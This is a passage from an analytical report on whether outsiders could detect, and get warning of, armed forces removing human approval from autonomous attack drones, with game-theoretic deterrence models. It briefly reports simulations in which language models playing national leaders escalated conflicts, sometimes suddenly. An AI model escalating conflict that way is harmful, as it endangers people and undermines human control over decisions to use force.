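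Publishing such evidence tells the other side which traces to remove. Coe and Vaynman mention research on this dilemma, in which exposing one violation makes the next one harder to detect. After August, Russian engineers had an obvious reason to encrypt their drones' computers. Beskrestnov seems to have been aware of the tension. According to the Ukrainian site DSnews, he said that the military was quietly working on countermeasures while his own priority was to inform people.

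### The same drone with an antenna

Zaporizhzhia was an easy case in one respect, because a drone without an antenna or a cable can't require a person's approval if nobody can send it one. A switchable weapon needs a link for the mode in which a person approves attacks, so its wreckage would contain an antenna whichever mode it had been using. A careful force would also encrypt the code to keep investigators from reading it.

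| Evidence | What it suggested in Zaporizhzhia | What it would suggest with an antenna and encrypted code |
|---|---|---|
| Antenna | None, so no operator could choose the target by radio | Nothing, because both modes are possible |
| Radio signals | None, which fits a drone without an operator | Little, because a drone can send video while choosing its own target |
| Computer | The drone could run recognition software | The same, but the drone may only have used it for lock-on |
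| Terrain images | The drone could navigate by itself | Unreadable |
| List of object types | The drone could find targets by itself | Unreadable |

Investigators who broke the encryption on a switchable drone would find both modes in its code, and would still need to know which one was active when it attacked. If a log recorded that setting, the explosion probably destroyed it. In Zaporizhzhia, the code showed what the drone could do, but the only evidence that it must have done so without an operator was the missing antenna.

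Another Russian drone, the MS001, may be close to this harder case. Particle.news' *Russia Fields Autonomous MS001 Drone Swarms Powered by Nvidia AI Chips* reports that captured debris included a Jetson Orin and a radio modem. It also says the drone chooses targets without outside commands, but doesn't explain how anyone ruled out an operator. The site only summarises other outlets' news, so the article is weak evidence even for which parts were found.

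A drone's behaviour in flight would still be useful evidence. CSIS, in its study of Russia's drone industry, judged the V2U to be autonomous partly because Ukrainian analysts found that it lacked the parts needed for an operator's control. But CSIS also relied on what the drones did, such as selecting targets independently and using visual markings to coordinate as a group. An antenna or encryption would not hide this behaviour. Defenders may also know when they were jamming, which an investigator with the wreckage does not. If a drone turns towards a new target while its link is down, its software has probably chosen that target. But the defenders would have to be sure that the jamming had worked, and diving drones look much alike.

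### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known dispute over a switchable weapon began in March 2021, when the UN's panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting there in 2020. The panel wrote that drones had hunted down the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops and convoys as they retreated from forces allied with the government in Tripoli. It listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, as a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator.

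This passage led to headlines about the first killing by an autonomous drone, but the panel did not clearly say that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone by itself. It described what the weapon was programmed to do, without showing which mode its users had selected in any attack. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised both autonomous and manual operation. After the headlines, its chief executive said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had a commercial reason to emphasise autonomy before the controversy and human control after it, so neither statement is strong evidence.

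Wreckage could show that the Kargu-2 had reached Libya, which mattered for the arms embargo the panel was monitoring, but not what the operator had done. The Molniya had no operator's link. The Kargu-2 had one, and the public evidence still doesn't show whether its users needed it. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal wrote that the Ukrainian test, if confirmed, would be the "first publicly reported use" of fully autonomous lethal weapons against people in combat. The journal either overlooked the UN report from five years earlier or treated it as unproven.

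If a Kargu-2 did attack people without human approval in 2020, the detection delay has so far lasted more than six years.

### Signs that might still show

Without wreckage that settles the question, outsiders would have to rely on indirect signs. Each has innocent explanations, and a force could hide or fake some of them.

| Sign | Why it could indicate a change | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
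| Tests | A force wants to know that the weapon works alone | Small trials stay secret, and public ones may be marketing |
| Radio silence | An autonomous drone needs no link | Cables and unfamiliar signals also hide a pilot, and autonomous drones can transmit |
| Attack tempo | Fewer people can launch more attacks at once | More crews or saved-up drones have the same effect |
| Training | A force needs fewer pilots and more planners | Soldiers learn quickly, and the force may keep its pilots for other work |
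| Leaks | Insiders know which settings a force uses | Sellers exaggerate, officials deny, and enemies invent |

Outsiders learn the most from tests that a state wants them to see. The Swedish flight in January 2026 became widely known because companies had products to sell. A government preparing to drop a restraint would want secrecy, and could test a recognition model on recorded video or in simulation, leaving nothing for satellites to photograph.

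During 2026, radio silence became a less reliable sign that a drone had no pilot. NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* reports that in November Russia increased its use of Molniya drones that a pilot controls through a cable up to 30 km long. These drones emit no radio signal. In July, according to InternetUA, Beskrestnov had already said that another fibre-optic drone was meant mainly, like the AI drones, to be invisible to Ukraine's radio reconnaissance. A piloted drone that does transmit can also seem silent if the listener has the wrong equipment. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is switching its cheap Molniya strike drones to digital video*, describes Beskrestnov's warning that Ukraine's analogue detectors will miss the new digital signal.

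A drone's silence is weaker evidence that it is autonomous when more piloted drones also seem silent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 percent of the drones over a city are autonomous and that all of those are silent. If 5 percent of the piloted drones seem silent, a silent drone has a 69 percent chance of being autonomous. If half of the piloted drones seem silent, the chance falls to 18 percent.

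Attack tempo is similarly ambiguous. Meduza reports that Russia launched the Zaporizhzhia drones in waves, which would be easier without a pilot for every drone, but an army could also launch waves by saving up drones and bringing in more crews. The number of attacks per operator would be a better measure, but outsiders can seldom count the operators. Even a sudden rise in attacks per operator might only mean that operators had begun to approve targets in lists instead of one at a time.

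Training is probably the weakest sign of the change. CSIS found that soldiers need at most a day to learn autonomous features, so there may be no new course for outsiders to notice. Closing pilot schools would attract attention, but a force would have little reason to close them until the new mode had worked for some time.

Leaks can reveal a setting that nobody can read from the wreckage, because an insider may know it. No Russian sensor could have established with certainty that the ten Ukrainian test drones had no link to an operator. According to Tom's Hardware, that detail came from Kokhanovskyy, speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. But his account was second-hand and came about two years after the test.

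Officials also give conflicting accounts. According to Meduza, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in an interview published in July that Ukrainian forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. But Danylo Tsvok, the head of the defence ministry's AI centre, has said that Ukraine is not building fully autonomous weapons. The two men may be using different definitions, or one may have been describing experiments and the other policy. An outsider who had heard only Tsvok would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what Ukraine was testing.

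Several signs together are better evidence than one, but they add less if they have a common cause. An army that switches from radio to fibre-optic cable makes its drones radio-silent and immune to jamming. More of its attacks then succeed, so their tempo may rise. An observer would see two of the signs in the table, even though a pilot was still choosing every target. In Coe and Vaynman's model, outsiders may miss a violation but never see one that did not happen. With autonomous weapons, they could easily make either mistake.

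## How much warning would remain

Warning time is the date of first use minus the date of the first sign that outsiders read correctly. If the detection delay runs from the start of preparations, and the first use is also the first effective one, then:

warning time = preparation time − detection delay

In one invented example, a state spends 24 months building up forces that it had agreed not to have, and a rival recognises the build-up nine months after it began. The rival has 24 − 9 = 15 months of warning. In a second invented example, a state takes one week to remove the approval gate from its drones and attacks with them at once. The rival recognises the change seven weeks after it began, so its warning time is 1 − 7 = −6 weeks, which means it finds out six weeks after the first attack.

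The second rival noticed the change after seven weeks, compared with nine months for the first, but still had no warning. It would have needed to notice within six days to get any.

The table applies the same subtraction to real weapons to give rough figures. It uses the preparation times estimated earlier and the best-documented detection delay, which is the one to two months before a Ukrainian specialist publicly identified Russia's autonomous Molniya drones. The first row covers attacks on missiles, and the others cover attacks over a cleared strip of front.

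| Weapon | Preparation time | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence with an automatic mode | Minutes to hours | −2 to −1 months |
| Strike drone with tested recognition software | Days to three weeks | About −2 months to −1 week |
| Strike drone with lock-on guidance only | One to six months | −1 to +5 months |
| Drone that a pilot steers by hand | Three to twelve months | +1 to +11 months |

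The positive figures are probably too high. Russia tested the Molniya in combat, where Ukraine recovered the wreckage, and the missing antenna showed that it had no radio link. If a force prepares entirely at home and outsiders learn of it only from the attacks, warning time is negative however long the preparation took.

### Capability and intention

Intelligence analysts can base a warning on what a rival is able to do or on what it intends to do. To judge ability, they count tanks, fuel and bridging equipment and work out what an army could attempt with them. To judge intent, they try to infer what the rival's leaders have decided from speeches, intercepted messages and informants. Equipment is bulky and slow to change, but leaders may not have decided yet, and a decision may be known to only five people, who can reverse it overnight.

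The two kinds of evidence overlap. Cynthia Grabo, a longtime American warning analyst, argued in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that an unusually large build-up is itself evidence of intention, since governments seldom go to such trouble for nothing. But analysts can misread a build-up. Before Egypt attacked on 6 October 1973, Israeli intelligence watched Egyptian troops mass along the Suez Canal and took it for an exercise, partly because it believed that Egypt would not attack until it had better long-range aircraft.

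Latent capability removes most of the overlap between evidence of what an army can do and evidence of what it intends. An army that wants to help tired pilots would fit its drones with the same recognition software as one that plans to remove the pilots later, so the software is poor evidence of which the army will do. An engineer with a captured drone may be able to establish that it can attack alone, but not whether the army has authorised it to, because the authorisation is in the army's orders.

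In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told American intelligence agencies to prioritise foreign AI technologies, their uses, and "AI governance and policies" that threaten national security. Foreign rules are some evidence of intention, though for most of the Second World War the US Navy's published instructions on submarine warfare did not match what its submarines did.

Incentives may be a better guide than rules to when a military will abandon human control. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting." One such incentive is jamming, which a rival can judge well because it operates the jammers that cut the drones' links. This helps the rival guess when the other side will be most tempted to remove human control, but not whether it will do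 so.

### Whether control would end gradually

The main objection to these calculations is that armed forces may give up human control one function at a time, over several years and largely in public, rather than in a single week. Outsiders would then have plenty of time to notice.

Some evidence suggests that human control is eroding gradually. US forces use an AI platform, the Maven Smart System, to find targets. According to GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before it gained large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She also says that the ability to check the results is eroding, although commanders still make the final decision. Five thousand targets a day averages one every 17 seconds. But many people work on them in parallel, and the forces do not strike every target they process, so this rate does not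 show how long anyone spends on a decision to attack.

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan fears that judgment will become "procedural rather than reflective". Both concerns are about approval in name only. That kind of decline has no date of first use, so nobody can calculate a warning time for it. The objection depends on whether outsiders could tell from visible steps that a force was about to stop asking for approval altogether.

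The United States took several such steps in 2026.

In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how American forces choose and deal with targets. It did not publish the text, and Bloomberg revealed the change on 25 June. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* ("The Pentagon revises its military targeting doctrine"; Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report. Under the existing procedures a human operator initiates each action, but under the new text AI could start some steps with human supervision.

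Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes the doctrine as describing "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and concludes that this ends the assumption that "a human always pulls the trigger." The quoted words don't establish that, because an action in targeting could be sending a drone for a second look or matching a weapon to a target. If "actions" includes firing, the doctrine does describe a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, but such a weapon would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09.

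Officials described the change as modernisation. According to Amoussou, a representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said it resulted from several years of work, and a defence official said that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The official's statement covers only the tools in use now. The doctrine also reportedly includes a warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", which suggests that there was no immediate plan to abandon human approval.

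The delay in reporting is more worrying than the document's wording. Bloomberg's report came eight to twelve weeks after the approval. If the document had instead been an order to remove the approval gate from drones with tested software, the drones could have been attacking without it for at least five weeks before the public heard of the order.

When Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, he talked mostly about buying and adapting drones faster. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he wants to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and move decisions and money closer to front-line units. The command's approved mission, given in a memo of 30 November, is to build cheap uncrewed forces in large numbers and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the weapons the enemy loses cost more than the ones it destroys.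 Vincent quotes nothing from the memo about human approval.

The command could still shorten preparation time, because engineers who work beside a front-line unit can change its software faster, whether they are improving a map or removing the approval gate. Hegseth is also creating career fields for "autonomous warfighters", but a force that kept a pilot for every drone would need them too.

A draft bill from the Senate Armed Services Committee is some evidence that the command is ordinary modernisation. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee recommended a robotics and autonomous systems command in the same bill that would require operators to be able to supervise autonomous weapons, so its members evidently saw no conflict between the two.

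News that a state has created a drone command should change an outsider's estimate only slightly, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst thinks a state has a 10 percent chance of being about to drop human approval. If 90 percent of states with that plan would first create a drone command, and 60 percent of states without it would too, the news should raise the analyst's estimate to only about 14 percent.

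CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million and that the request for fiscal year 2027 was about $54 billion. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth also put one manager in charge of the department's uncrewed systems in July 2026. Both steps show how much the Pentagon wants drones, but not whether it plans to remove their operators, since drones with operators also cost money.

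The number of operators would be a better sign. At three to six people per drone, 10,000 drones in the air at once would need 30,000 to 60,000 people. Congress sets the size of each service every year, so a plan to fly that many drones without that many people would show up in public documents. Such a plan might only mean that each operator would approve attacks for many drones, but it would at least rule out keeping three to six people on each one.

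The revision of Directive 3000.09 deserves the most attention because it directly concerns human judgment. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a version that speeds up fielding, compresses testing or "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement". He had some reason to worry, since the Arms Control Association thinks Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy for suppliers implies that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to put reliability first.

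A new text would be a much clearer sign than a new headquarters if it dropped the senior review before fielding or approved the autonomous modes of weapons now in service as semi-autonomous. Such a text might not be public, though, since the June memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

Together, the American steps look more like modernisation than like preparations to drop human approval. But a government that was going to drop it would probably take most of the same steps first, perhaps before it had decided to. The public can watch much of the process, as the objection says, but it mostly sees preparation time getting shorter. A force could spend three years openly building drones, software and a command, then remove the approval gate in a secret update that takes a week. Outsiders who had reasonably read everything before the update as modernisation would have had no warning in the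 sense used here.

### Who would be warned, and what they could do

Different groups can get different amounts of warning of the same event. Warning reached Ukrainian specialists five days before the deaths in Zaporizhzhia and the wider public 49 days after them. It reached neither group before the Russian tests began in May.

The responses below are judgements about what each audience could realistically do.

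| Audience | With a day | With a month | With a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival military | Hide vehicles, alert air-defence crews, switch its own weapons if they are ready | Put up nets and decoys, update detection software, move interceptors | Build new defences, or autonomous drones of its own |
| Public and legislature at home | Demand an explanation | Hold hearings, organise protests | Pass a law or cut the funding |
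| Treaty partners and allies | Consult one another | Share intelligence, call a meeting, threaten sanctions | Impose sanctions together, or negotiate new limits |

A rival military can do the most with a short warning, and it also needs one the most, because its jammers would suddenly protect it less. A month is a long time in the war in Ukraine, where engineers can update a detection network in about a week. In peacetime, a rival would probably achieve much less in a month, since it would have less urgency and no wreckage to study.

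The public and the legislature may find out that human control has been abandoned later than the enemy does, because they are not where the drones strike. The Pentagon can also waive or revise its directive without their agreement, as an expert quoted by Small Wars Journal points out. CNN reports that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they can use AI. Hegseth has told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", and the senators have few independent ways to check that claim.

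Congress is also slow. About a week after writing to Hegseth, Gallego had received no reply. The House version of the annual defence bill is less specific than the Senate's and leaves more to the Pentagon. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can go out of date in six months. Congress can at least require disclosure. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing, which might reveal a change sooner than a leak would.

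Treaty partners have not agreed on what would count as abandoning human control. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to The Cove, Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care". An ally that learned of a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop could not easily tell whether the change violated any of these standards. Governments might spend their month of warning arguing about whether human control had been abandoned.

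A treaty with a clear definition would help, but its members would still need time to act. The negotiators of the Iran deal wanted a year, and no weapon in the table of warning times reliably gives that much. The June memorandum should help American allies a little, because it orders the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing US intelligence on threatening foreign AI.

### Whether the warning has already been given

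A second objection is that if everyone knows a weapon could attack without approval, they have already been warned and lack only the date. Some soldiers talk this way. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, a former deputy head of US Army Futures Command, told Task & Purpose reporter Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI, whereas the United States does not. An American commander who believes him can prepare without waiting for a leaked order.

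General notice that a rival could remove human control is enough for some preparations. Nets, decoys and interceptors work against drones with or without a pilot, so an army can buy them now and lose little if its rival never changes the setting. Intelligence officers call such notice strategic warning, as distinct from tactical warning, which is notice that an attack is close.

Other responses depend on knowing when a rival will drop human approval. If the rival had, for example, a 2 percent chance of doing so in any given month, the chance within five years would be 1 − 0.98^60, or about 70 percent. That would easily justify spending on defences, but no army can keep its crews on full alert and its vehicles hidden for five years.

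The objection also assumes that outsiders know more than they do. Patriot's automatic mode is widely known, but few people outside the Ukrainian forces know which drones carry recognition software good enough to find and attack targets without an operator. Outsiders also can't be sure when human approval will be dropped, or whether it ever will be. An analyst who had taken Ukraine's reported ten-drone test for a decision to drop it would have been wrong.

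General notice is most useful to a legislature, which can do little with any other kind. A law takes about a year to pass, and if Congress waited for proof that the Pentagon was removing human approval from drones that were otherwise ready, it would start work on the law after the drones had begun to attack without it.

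## Whether a fast switch weakens or steadies mutual restraint

Suppose two armies at war both have drones that could attack without human approval, but both still require operators to approve attacks. Either army could drop that requirement within days, and the other might not notice for weeks. This may make their restraint fragile, because each has a reason to act first. It may also make their restraint steadier, because neither can stay ahead for long if the other can follow at once. Nuclear strategists have argued about a similar problem since 1946, and both arguments draw on their work.

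### The fear of going second

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, studied how two sides that prefer peace can still end up fighting. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), he asked whether each side's fear of the other's fear could turn a small risk of attack into a large one through what he called a "multiplier" effect. His example was a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

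Schelling found that fear alone does not produce this effect between two rational sides that know the risks. Let peace be worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack *h*, being surprised −*h*, and a simultaneous attack 0. A side does better by attacking only if the chance that the other will attack regardless is above 1 − *h*. If a successful surprise is worth half as much as peace, that chance has to be above 50 percent. If it is lower for both sides, neither attacks, and worrying about the other's worries changes nothing. If it is higher for either side, both attack.

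The calculation about attacking can also be applied to dropping human approval. If dropping it first is worth 90 percent as much as mutual restraint, a 10 percent chance that the enemy will drop it anyway is enough to end the restraint.

Fear builds up step by step if each side responds to it by becoming quicker to react. Schelling gave the example of a warning system. A frightened government accepts weaker evidence of an incoming attack, so it is more likely to strike because of a false alarm, and this gives its rival a reason to accept weaker evidence too. Neither can check the other's standard of evidence, because it is an instruction, not a piece of equipment. An army could do the same by loading the autonomous mode in advance and letting local commanders switch it on whenever they suspect the enemy has switched on its own.

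In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, who both want a ban on autonomous weapons, apply Cold War ideas about stability to these weapons. They describe a crisis in which two swarms of drones operate close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waits may be destroyed. The software could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and start a war. American and Soviet warning systems also raised false alarms during the Cold War, but people had 10 to 30 minutes to check them before a ballistic missile would have landed.

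Altmann and Sauer compare this with the flash crash of May 2010, when high-speed trading programs helped cause a plunge in American share prices. Automatic circuit breakers stopped the fall by suspending trading. Two opposing armies have no outside authority that could step in this way.

Altmann and Sauer also expect deliberate attacks to become more common. Swarms are cheap, put no soldiers at risk and can overwhelm defences from many directions, so the side that attacks first could gain a large advantage. Their argument is about the weapons, not about an army turning off human approval. But if attacking first is an advantage and turning off approval takes minutes, each side has a reason to fear that the other will turn it off first.

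Newer evidence about escalation is only loosely relevant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites simulations in which language models played national leaders. All five models in one study escalated the conflict, sometimes suddenly. But those models chose between actions such as trade deals, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, while a drone's recognition software only has to find a target such as a truck.

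### Deterrence by the ability to follow

The hopeful position starts from the fact that nobody can forget how to build a weapon. Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, traces the position's history in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010). An American plan of 1946, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, would have put nuclear plants under an international authority. The authority could not have stopped a country from seizing the plants on its own soil, so the planners wanted to spread them among several countries. If one seized its plants, the others could seize theirs and not fall behind.

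Jonathan Schell, who campaigned for disarmament, developed the idea in his 1984 book *The Abolition*. Countries would give up their nuclear weapons but stay ready to rebuild them, to a degree set by treaty. A country that broke the treaty would gain little because its rivals would soon rearm. Ford quotes Schell as writing that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". In 1997 Michael Mazarr edited a book on "virtual nuclear arsenals", a less drastic version in which countries would partly dismantle their weapons and keep the parts. They could then threaten to rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

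If the same logic holds for drones, an army that dropped human approval would soon be fighting drones that did not need approval either. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said something close to this in March 2016. He said that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except in areas such as cyber warfare that move too fast for people, but that it might face "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would then have to decide how to compete. A rival could take this as a threat that the United States would follow its lead, which might deter it, or as a sign that the Pentagon already expected to do so.

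Sauer (2016), in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'*, is confident that other countries would follow if a leading country fielded autonomous weapons. He considers this a danger because it would fuel an arms race. In Schell's view, that same certainty deters the first country. Both can be right, since a threat that deters a violation also guarantees a bad outcome if the violation happens anyway.

Human approval suits this kind of deterrence well in one respect, because a follower whose drones are ready has nothing to rebuild, and its drones are much harder to destroy in advance than a few bomb factories.

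Schell also wanted to put time between the world and a nuclear war, and a fast switch serves that purpose badly. Roy McFarlane explains in a 1984 review of *The Abolition* that if countries take the warheads off their missiles, they are as far from annihilation as the time needed to put them back, and that dismantling the warheads extends that time to months or years. McFarlane was disappointed that the plan still relied on deterrence, but he thought the added time was valuable. An approval gate adds almost no time if the weapon already has a working autonomous mode.

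For the threat to follow to deter an army, that army must also expect to be worse off if both sides switch. Nuclear rearmament meets this condition because it would bring back the risk of annihilation for everyone. But if both armies dropped human approval, the result might suit one of them, such as an army that is short of soldiers or suffers more from jamming, and the prospect of its enemy following would not deter it. This may be part of why Russia began testing its autonomous Molniya drones in combat in May 2026, although Ukraine has many drone makers and could probably have followed. Russia may equally have expected Ukraine to hold back, or not have considered the question at all.

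### The objections from nuclear strategy

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, criticised plans to rely on rearmament after nuclear disarmament. He predicted that a dozen or so countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their bombs and would already have chosen targets for attacks on one another's nuclear plants. In a serious crisis each would start to rearm, if only because it expected the others to, so "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." The first to finish could bomb its enemy's plants, or threaten to, and demand surrender.

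Schelling allowed that countries might deter one another by promising to match any rearmament promptly. He also imagined rivals agreeing in an emergency to rebuild small arsenals together, under inspection. But he thought nobody had studied such a world nearly as carefully as strategists had studied ordinary nuclear deterrence.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who believed that nuclear weapons keep the peace, expected nuclear disarmament to run into trouble even before a crisis. Warheads are small enough to hide in a van, so some countries would be tempted to keep a few. He argues in *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?* that because some might cheat, all would have a strong reason to. If one country later came to fear for its survival, there would be a "mad scramble to rearm".

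In *The Power of Abolition*, his reply to a study of nuclear disarmament, Schell conceded that if a power like Russia broke a disarmament agreement, other countries could do nothing to stop it except return to nuclear arms. He argued that a world without nuclear weapons would still be much safer.

Schelling's objection is weaker for drones than for nuclear weapons. A country with the only three nuclear weapons in the world could force its enemies to surrender, whereas an army that was the only one using autonomous drones for a week would probably just gain some ground. The drones of the army that switches second are also scattered among hundreds of units, so its enemy could not prevent the switch by bombing a few buildings. Waltz's objection is stronger for drones, because a software setting is even easier to hide than a warhead. An army that cannot tell whether its enemy still requires human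 approval has less reason to keep requiring it.

### How long a violator would be alone

In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016), nuclear policy expert James Acton asks under what conditions states would have little incentive to rearm out of fear that an adversary might. A simple model can explore when states would have little incentive to drop human approval out of the same fear. The model is this report's own, not a published result, and its numbers are invented unless stated otherwise.

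One army, the violator, drops approval while its rival keeps it. The violator gains *g* per day for as long as it is alone. Once the rival follows, the violator loses *c* per day, compared with a war in which both had kept approval. Later days count for less, partly because the war may end, and *r* is the rate at which their value falls. If the violator is alone for *T* days, then:

- its total gain while alone is (*g*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*rT*))
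- its total loss afterwards is (*c*/*r*)e^(−*rT*)

The violation pays if the gain is larger than the loss, which happens when

*T* > (1/*r*) ln(1 + *c*/*g*)

Suppose *r* is 0.02, so a gain five weeks away counts about half as much as one today, and the daily loss is half the daily gain. The threshold is then 50 × ln 1.5, or about 20 days. An army benefits from dropping approval only if it expects its rival to take longer than that to follow.

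The threshold depends heavily on both numbers:

| Loss compared with gain (*c*/*g*) | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.02 | *r* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 days | 5 days | 2 days |
| 0.5 | 41 days | 20 days | 8 days |
| 2 | 110 days | 55 days | 22 days |

An army that expects the war to end soon has a high *r*, so it needs less time as the only violator for the violation to be worthwhile. This fits the common fear that a state close to defeat will drop its restraints. If the army would be no worse off after its rival followed, *c* is zero or negative and the violation is worthwhile immediately.

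The time alone can be worked out from the two armies' preparation times and the detection delay:

1. On day 0, the violator decides to drop approval and starts to prepare.
2. It begins effective attacks when its own preparation time is over.
3. The rival recognises what is happening after the detection delay, and starts to prepare.
4. The rival follows when its preparation time is over.

So *T* is the detection delay plus the rival's preparation time, minus the violator's preparation time. In the next table, an army takes 7 days to prepare if its drones have tested recognition software and 90 days if they have only lock-on guidance. The detection delay is either a short 10 days or 45 days, the middle of the one to two months that Ukraine took to identify the Molniya publicly.

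| Violator and rival | Time alone, 10-day delay | Time alone, 45-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Both need 7 days | 10 days | 45 days |
| Both need 90 days | 10 days | 45 days |
| Violator needs 7, rival needs 90 | 93 days | 128 days |
| Violator needs 90, rival needs 7 | −73 days | −38 days |

If two armies need the same time to switch, whether a week or three months, their preparation times cancel out and only the detection delay matters. With the 20-day threshold, dropping human approval benefits an army if its rival takes 45 days to notice, but not if the rival takes 10. A faster switch still helps a violator indirectly, because shorter preparations are usually easier to hide.

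Quick detection also makes switching second less risky. If both armies are ready to switch and each would detect the other's switch within 10 days, the one that switches second is at a disadvantage for up to 10 days. Avoiding that disadvantage is a poor reason to switch first, unless those 10 days could decide the war.

When two armies are unequal, the one with the latent capability has a large advantage. It can be the only side using weapons without human control for three or four months. Its rival can never be the only one, because the better-prepared army would notice the preparations and be ready first, which is why the rival's figures are negative. The threat that the other side will follow therefore deters only the weaker army, which can also do less harm.

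The weaker army can remove the stronger army's incentive to drop human approval by catching up, but only if detection is fast. With a 10-day detection delay, catching up cuts the stronger army's time alone from 93 days to 10, and neither army has a reason to drop approval. With a 45-day delay, it cuts that time from 128 days to 45, still well above the threshold, and raises the weaker army's time alone from −38 days to 45. Both armies are then tempted to drop approval, when previously only the stronger one was. Neither could easily tell whether the other was catching up to deter a violation or to commit one.

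A follower might also catch up by copying. Altmann and Sauer point out that software is easy to copy and to steal over computer networks. The computer in the Molniya drones was not encrypted, so Ukrainian engineers could in principle have learned from its code how to build something similar. They would still have had to adapt it to their own drones, which could take several weeks.

### False alarms

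The model assumes that the rival drops human approval for attacks only after a real violation. But an army that expects to be tricked may drop it in response to a violation that never happened. Its enemy will then see drones attacking without approval and drop it too.

If each of two armies had a 1 percent chance per month of wrongly concluding that the other had dropped approval, the chance that at least one would do so within two years would be about 38 percent (1 − 0.99^48). Waiting for better evidence would reduce the number of mistakes but give a real violator more time alone. If an army could recognise a violation in 10 days but spent another two weeks making sure, the violator's time alone would rise to 24 days, past the 20-day threshold.

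Germany's accidental raid on London in August 1940 is a warning about fast retaliation. Both air forces could strike back almost at once, and this did nothing to preserve their mutual restraint. Germany was under other pressures to bomb the city, so the mistake was probably not the only cause of the mass attack that followed.

An agreed procedure for responding to violations might help preserve mutual restraint. Brookings (2012) describes research on nuclear abolition that calls for clear rules on how major powers might consider rearming after a violation. For drones, such rules could set out what evidence justifies dropping human approval in response, and for how long. They would be hard to apply when the evidence is a wrecked drone that could have been in either mode. A government that wanted to drop approval anyway could also accuse its enemy of doing so first, and outsiders would struggle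 to disprove the accusation.

### A first strike that decides the war

The model also assumes that the rival is still able to follow. Let *q* be the chance that the violator's first attacks prevent the rival from ever doing so, in which case the violator keeps its daily gain for the rest of the war. The condition becomes

*T* > (1/*r*) ln[(1 − *q*)(1 + *c*/*g*)]

With the same numbers as before, a 10 percent chance of a decisive strike lowers the threshold from 20 days to 15, and a 20 percent chance lowers it to 9. At one chance in three the threshold is zero, so a side gains by dropping human approval however quickly its rival could follow. Whether the rival's ability to follow deters that step therefore depends quite heavily on Altmann and Sauer's claim that swarms favour the side that attacks first.

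The reported uses so far, including the ten-drone test in Ukraine, were far from decisive. In an existing war both armies are already spread out and on guard, and piloted drones can do much of what autonomous ones can. A surprise attack in peacetime is more worrying, because aircraft may be parked in the open and commanders may be at home. Altmann and Sauer add that swarms might threaten nuclear forces, and that this possibility would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous even if the attacker doubted it would succeed.

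Removing human approval would probably add only part of the danger of a surprise attack. An army can launch one with piloted drones if it has enough crews and its links to the drones work, which is more likely before the enemy starts jamming. Without operators, it could send more drones at once.

### Several rivals

With more than two countries, a violator is alone only until the first of its rivals also abandons human control. This shortens its time alone, since one rival may notice sooner than the others or be better prepared. But that rival may not be the one the violator is fighting, in which case the violator loses little.

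More countries also mean a greater chance that one of them will drop approval first. If ten countries each had a 5 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is about 40 percent. Each country that followed would also alarm its own neighbours, including those with no part in the original dispute.

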